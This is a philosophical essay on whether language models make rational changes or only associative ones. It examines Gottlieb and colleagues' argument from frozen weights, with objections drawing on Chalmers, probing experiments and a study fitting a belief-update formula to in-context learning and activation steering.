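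Operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an action make it more or less frequent, seems a closer match. It is also the ancestor of reinforcement learning. This correction hardly affects the argument, because operant conditioning is associative learning too, but A1 and A2 should therefore list more procedures.

Users and developers can also change a model's settings. The best known is temperature, which controls how often the system picks a token other than the most probable one. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to an electrode that makes you think of food whenever you try to solve an equation. The electrode's effect on your thoughts isn't evidence of how you normally do mathematics. They conclude that changing the temperature doesn't directly change any particular transition.

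Finally, people can chat with a model, which in this argument includes any use of a prompt. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then gives 4 alone. The model answers 9, as if it had worked out the rule "double it and add one". Gottlieb and colleagues accept that this looks like real learning and not much like associative learning. But they deny that it is a rational change, and their argument depends mostly on this denial.

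### Why a prompt is not supposed to give a model a reason

Suppose a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, a user replies that Baltimore isn't in Texas, and the model corrects itself. It seems to have responded to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues think that it can't have done so, and their argument has five steps:

1. A rational change has to work through a reason that actually moves the thinker, which philosophers call a motivating reason. Being healthy is a good reason to eat vegetables, but it isn't the motivating reason of someone who eats them only to please their parents.
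2. A consideration can move a thinker in this way only if the thinker believes it. Some philosophers identify the motivating reason with the belief itself, others with the proposition believed, and others with a fact, but all three views require the belief.
3. Beliefs are standing states, which a person keeps even while asleep, and a language model would store such states in its weights.
4. Chatting leaves the weights unchanged.
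5. So nothing in a prompt can become a belief of the model's, or a reason that moves it.

The user's sentence about Baltimore therefore justifies the correction, but it isn't the model's reason for making it. On Gottlieb and colleagues' argument, models may have many beliefs from training but can't gain any from a prompt.

The three also consider whether a rational change might need only a shift of attention. A prompt directs a transformer's attention to some tokens more than others. They doubt that this is attention in the psychological sense, but their main reply uses the philosopher Susanna Siegel's theory that attention can be rational or irrational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. Someone who turns towards a gunshot is neither rational nor irrational, but an employer who skips parts of a CV because of a conclusion drawn from a prejudice is irrational. To decide whether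 a model's attention is like the employer's, we would first have to know whether the model makes inferences, which was the original question.

This reply rebuts the claim that attention proves inference, but it doesn't show that inference is absent. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves say that chatting "at the very best" leaves the evidence as it was.

### How sharp the line is between association and inference

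In 2019, before the current debate, the philosopher Cameron Buckner objected to the distinction between association and inference. As Gottlieb and colleagues describe his view, the simplest inferences are refined associations, in which an animal judges that its present situation resembles earlier ones. Lions in one game reserve, for example, normally avoid giraffes, whose kicks can kill, but have learned to attack those stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness who sees a giraffe there classes it as safe prey and attacks.

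If Buckner is right, a transition can be both associative and inferential. Some in-context learning fits this description well. Gao and Gao's circuit for arbitrary labels, which looks up examples of the same class, is at least superficially like what the lioness does.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't need a perfectly sharp line, only that every actual way of directly changing a model is a form of extinction or counterconditioning. This defends the word "associative" in their conclusion, but it doesn't answer Buckner, because if some associations are inferences, showing that a model associates doesn't show that it fails to infer.

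A second challenge comes from psychologists such as Jan De Houwer, who argue that conditioning in people works by forming and testing propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a child whose father makes dinner as soon as he comes home. The child may come to associate his arrival with dinner, or may learn the proposition "if Daddy is home, dinner will come soon". If the father then often comes home without cooking, an association would fade through extinction, but a child who had learned the proposition would also have good evidence against it and might give it up. We therefore can't tell from a change that looks like extinction which of the two the child had.

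The best reply is that A1 applies only where reasons have no effect. Telling the child that dinner will be late tonight would change a belief immediately, whereas a mere association would change only after many evenings without dinner. This reply saves A1 but makes the evidence from pretraining much weaker, because repeated examples would change a model's predictions whether it associates or infers. To distinguish the two, we have to check whether telling the model something also changes its predictions.

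### When the training data are statements

Developers can tell a model a fact by training it on a sentence that states it. Psychologists have studied how statements affect people's implicit attitudes, the quick positive or negative reactions that many researchers regard as associations. In some experiments, reading one statement about a group changed these reactions more than repeatedly seeing the group paired with pleasant or unpleasant things. In others, people read that a man had broken into a building and apparently ransacked it, and they reacted negatively to him. When they then learned that he had gone in to save people from a fire, their reaction immediately became positive. Defenders of the propositional view count such results as evidence that implicit attitudes are not mere associations.

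The same reasoning counts against the claim that training changes models only by extinction or counterconditioning. This objection is ours, based on published experiments. Out-of-context reasoning is hard to explain this way, because a model that replies in German as Pangolin has read only descriptions of that behaviour, not examples it could repeat. Directly editing a model's weights to change one fact can also affect its other answers. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes a model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

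Gottlieb and colleagues set model editing aside, but suspect that their analysis would cover it. They could reply that associations explain both results, as Lampinen and colleagues suggest for Pangolin. "Eiffel Tower" may bring up "Rome" without any reasoning. The edit also seemed fragile. The model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked for a tower in Rome, and it handled "cheese" and the French "fromage" separately. The reversal curse is similar, since someone who really believed that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film could normally also name its director.

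This reply is fairly convincing for many facts that models learn in training, but it leaves a problem with the toy example. "Sleep" and "furiously" are words, and Gottlieb and colleagues' thesis is about transitions between thoughts about the world. A model that becomes less likely to write "furiously" has changed its prediction of a word, and we need a further argument to show that this changed a transition between thoughts. The same is true of people, who often change how they phrase a thought without changing the thought.

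### Whether a belief can last only as long as a conversation

Chalmers places standing beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, in a model's weights. In the same passage he places active judgements, the thoughts that occupy someone at a given moment, in the activations, which a prompt changes. Gottlieb and colleagues cite him for the claim that a model's beliefs are in its weights, but this matches only what he says about standing beliefs.

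Judgements of this kind may be enough for acting on a reason. This objection is our own, though it uses Chalmers's distinction. A driver who sees a child run into the road brakes because she judges that there is a child in front of her. She acts on that judgement at once, whether or not it leaves anything in long-term memory. Gottlieb and colleagues count judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs and desires, so their definition of thinking allows this.

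Their best reply is that a thought can be active without the thinker accepting it. Someone can suppose for the sake of argument that it is raining without reaching for an umbrella. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues more generally that a system can represent the world without having beliefs, because beliefs have to meet particular standards of correctness. A model that reads about Zorvathine may be treating the sentence as a supposition or as part of a story. This is a serious difficulty, but it concerns the role the information plays in the model and no longer depends on the weights being frozen.

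We also raise a related objection of our own, about people who can't form lasting memories. Suppose someone with severe amnesia hears that it is raining, picks up an umbrella, and a few minutes later has forgotten why. It would be strange to deny that they briefly believed it was raining and took the umbrella because of that. One could reply that their brain still changes a little while they hold the thought, perhaps even in the connections between neurons, and that the thought is connected to a lifetime of other beliefs. But we can say why they took the umbrella without knowing which part of the brain held the thought.

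Information from a prompt doesn't have to be active the whole time either. The keys and values for the sentence about Zorvathine stay in the cache throughout the conversation, but later steps may give them almost no attention for many pages, until a question about the metal comes up. The sentence has then produced something like a short-lived standing state, so the difference between weights and activations doesn't match the difference between standing beliefs and active judgements. Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that the cache is more like a notebook a person consults than like a belief. But the cache contains the results of the model's own processing, not just the original words.

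A prompt does not actually update the model's weights, so it would be hasty to say that the prompt changes the model's beliefs through an implicit weight update.

Experiments that look inside models also count against a purely associative picture, in which one idea only brings up another. Chalmers describes several in which researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from a model's activations. After a model read that a key was in a chest, a probe could detect this from the activations. More recent probes could tell which person in a short text lived in which country, so the activations must have recorded, for example, that Greg lives in Italy, and not just the separate ideas of Greg and Italy.

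A probe may find information that the model never uses, but researchers can test for this by changing the activations. In a model trained on the board game Othello, they altered the activations that represented a piece's colour, and the model made moves that suited the altered board. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods of this kind are too fragile to settle whether models have beliefs, and that interpretability research should be based on behaviour. For the present dispute, their argument leads back to how models respond to reasons, which they do mostly in conversation.

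Theories of belief don't establish that beliefs must be stored in the weights either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes representationalist theories, which look for an internal representation of what is believed, from dispositionalist theories, which look at how the believer behaves. Neither description includes a requirement for how long a belief must last. Chalmers also suggests that when a model's answer depends on how someone prompts it, we might say it has something like context-relative beliefs, much as people sometimes half believe things.

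### Who would hold the belief

The argument from frozen weights also assumes that the model is the believer. The same weights may serve thousands of conversations at once. One user may write that Zorvathine melts when cooled, while another writes that it melts when heated. If the model is the believer, neither user has changed its beliefs, but if each conversation has its own believer, each user may have changed the beliefs of the one in their conversation.

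Chalmers defends a view of the second kind in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity that is tied to the memory of one conversation and has "quasi-beliefs". According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), he doesn't identify this entity with the model, partly because models stay the same during a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues argue from the same fact that a prompt can't create a belief. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) takes the related view that it may be useful to treat the characters in such conversations as having beliefs that continue from one message to the next.

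Gottlieb and colleagues mention the question in a footnote, say that they will often mean the underlying model, and hope that nothing depends on the choice. The choice matters a good deal, because their third step is much less plausible if the believer is the conversation. They can still reply that quasi-beliefs may not be beliefs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that Chalmers leaves this open. It adds that developers train language models to reproduce human conversation, so imitation could explain why a model acts as if it believed something. An animal doesn't learn pain behaviour by copying other animals, so its behaviour is better evidence that it is in pain.

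### Treating the prompt as evidence

If prompts can work as reasons, a stronger case should usually have a larger effect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Eric Bigelow and colleagues, models mathematically how this might work. Like Xie and colleagues, they treat the examples in a prompt as evidence about a hidden concept, here usually a personality. They also study activation steering, which adds a vector to the language model's activations, as in the function-vector experiments. They treat it as changing the concept's prior probability.

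In the main experiments, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make a given statement, such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that all fitted one personality. The five personalities included a psychopathic one, a narcissistic one and one that finds life meaningless. The researchers made each steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of text from its average activations on a contrasting set.

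Their formula for the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the matching answer is

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am.

Here b reflects the model's initial tendency, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The researchers estimate the four constants b, γ, α and a from the model's behaviour.

Suppose that b is −4, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and a is 2. Without steering, one example gives log odds of −4 + 1 = −3, or a probability of about 5%. Sixteen examples give −4 + 4 = 0, or 50%, and 36 examples give 2, or 88%. The personality's effect is therefore small at first, grows fairly quickly and then levels off. Steering with a strength of 1 adds 2 to the log odds, so four examples are enough to reach 50%.

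The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted how many examples the model needed before the matching answer became the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97.

Bigelow and colleagues describe all this as a change in the model's beliefs. If that is right, prompts change beliefs while the weights stay fixed, which contradicts the third step of Gottlieb and colleagues' argument. This use of the study is our own. In the study, "belief" means a probability inferred from the model's yes-or-no answers. Gottlieb and colleagues could say that an associative link can also strengthen along an S-shaped curve, and that a model may predict what a psychopath would answer without believing anything about itself. Steering shifts the same odds but gives the model no reason to change its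 answer. However, under Bayes' rule, a change in the prior can have the same effect as a change in the evidence.

The study's formula describes average behaviour, not single answers, and covers only whether one concept applies. Each further example also counts for less than the one before, whereas an ideal reasoner would give equal weight to equally informative, independent examples. The results show that a prompt's effect can be orderly and proportionate, as the effect of evidence should be, but not that the model accepts the evidence as a reason.

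### A change that fits neither category

We have a further objection to A2. According to A2, only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a model's transitions, and Gottlieb and colleagues accept that chatting seems to be neither. If chatting changes transitions directly, A2 is false, even if the change isn't rational.

Their best reply is that chatting doesn't change any transition. They find it "a bit forced" to speak of changing a model whose weights are frozen. Someone who thinks of pepper on hearing "salt" may think of vinegar on hearing "salt on your chips". The longer phrase triggers a different link, but the link between salt and pepper is as strong as before. Similarly, a prompt might trigger different links in the weights without altering any of them.

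Reasons often work like this in people too. If you tell someone that the shop now opens on Sundays, you give them new information and their old conclusion no longer follows, but you don't change the way they reason. If this counts as a rational change in a person, we need another ground for not counting it as one in a model. The only one Gottlieb and colleagues offer is that a prompt can't create beliefs, which is the most doubtful part of their argument.

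Their argument also has the odd result of excluding from belief the information that models use most as a believer would. It places all of a model's beliefs in the weights, but models often fail to draw simple conclusions, such as reversals, from facts stored there, and draw them easily from facts in the prompt.

Induction heads are a simple example of the same difficulty. They can complete any repeated pair of tokens, even if the weights contain no link between the two. Gottlieb and colleagues define a purely associative transition as one that depends only on stored links, so this kind of completion doesn't seem to qualify unless the cache counts as a store of links.

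That doesn't make it an inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, episodic reinforcement learning, in which a program compares a new situation with every situation it has stored. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that such a program goes beyond association because it applies the same procedure whatever the situations contain. But it compares overall similarity, whereas a logical inference depends on how the parts of a thought fit together. Gottlieb and colleagues could also say that an induction head is only a part of the system. Our visual system makes something like inferences about distance and shape, yet we don't normally say we infer what we see.

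The lutefisk example suggests a more direct test of whether prompts work as reasons. Researchers could give a model an invented fact and several consequences to work out, then tell it that the source of the fact was unreliable. If the fact only set up an association, mentioning it again should strengthen its influence, even in a sentence that discredits it. A model that responds to reasons should withdraw the conclusions that depend on the fact and keep those that have other support. Models have read many human corrections, so imitation could explain a simple retraction. Imitation would be a less likely explanation if the model could pick out the right conclusions to withdraw in a large, unfamiliar set of invented facts.
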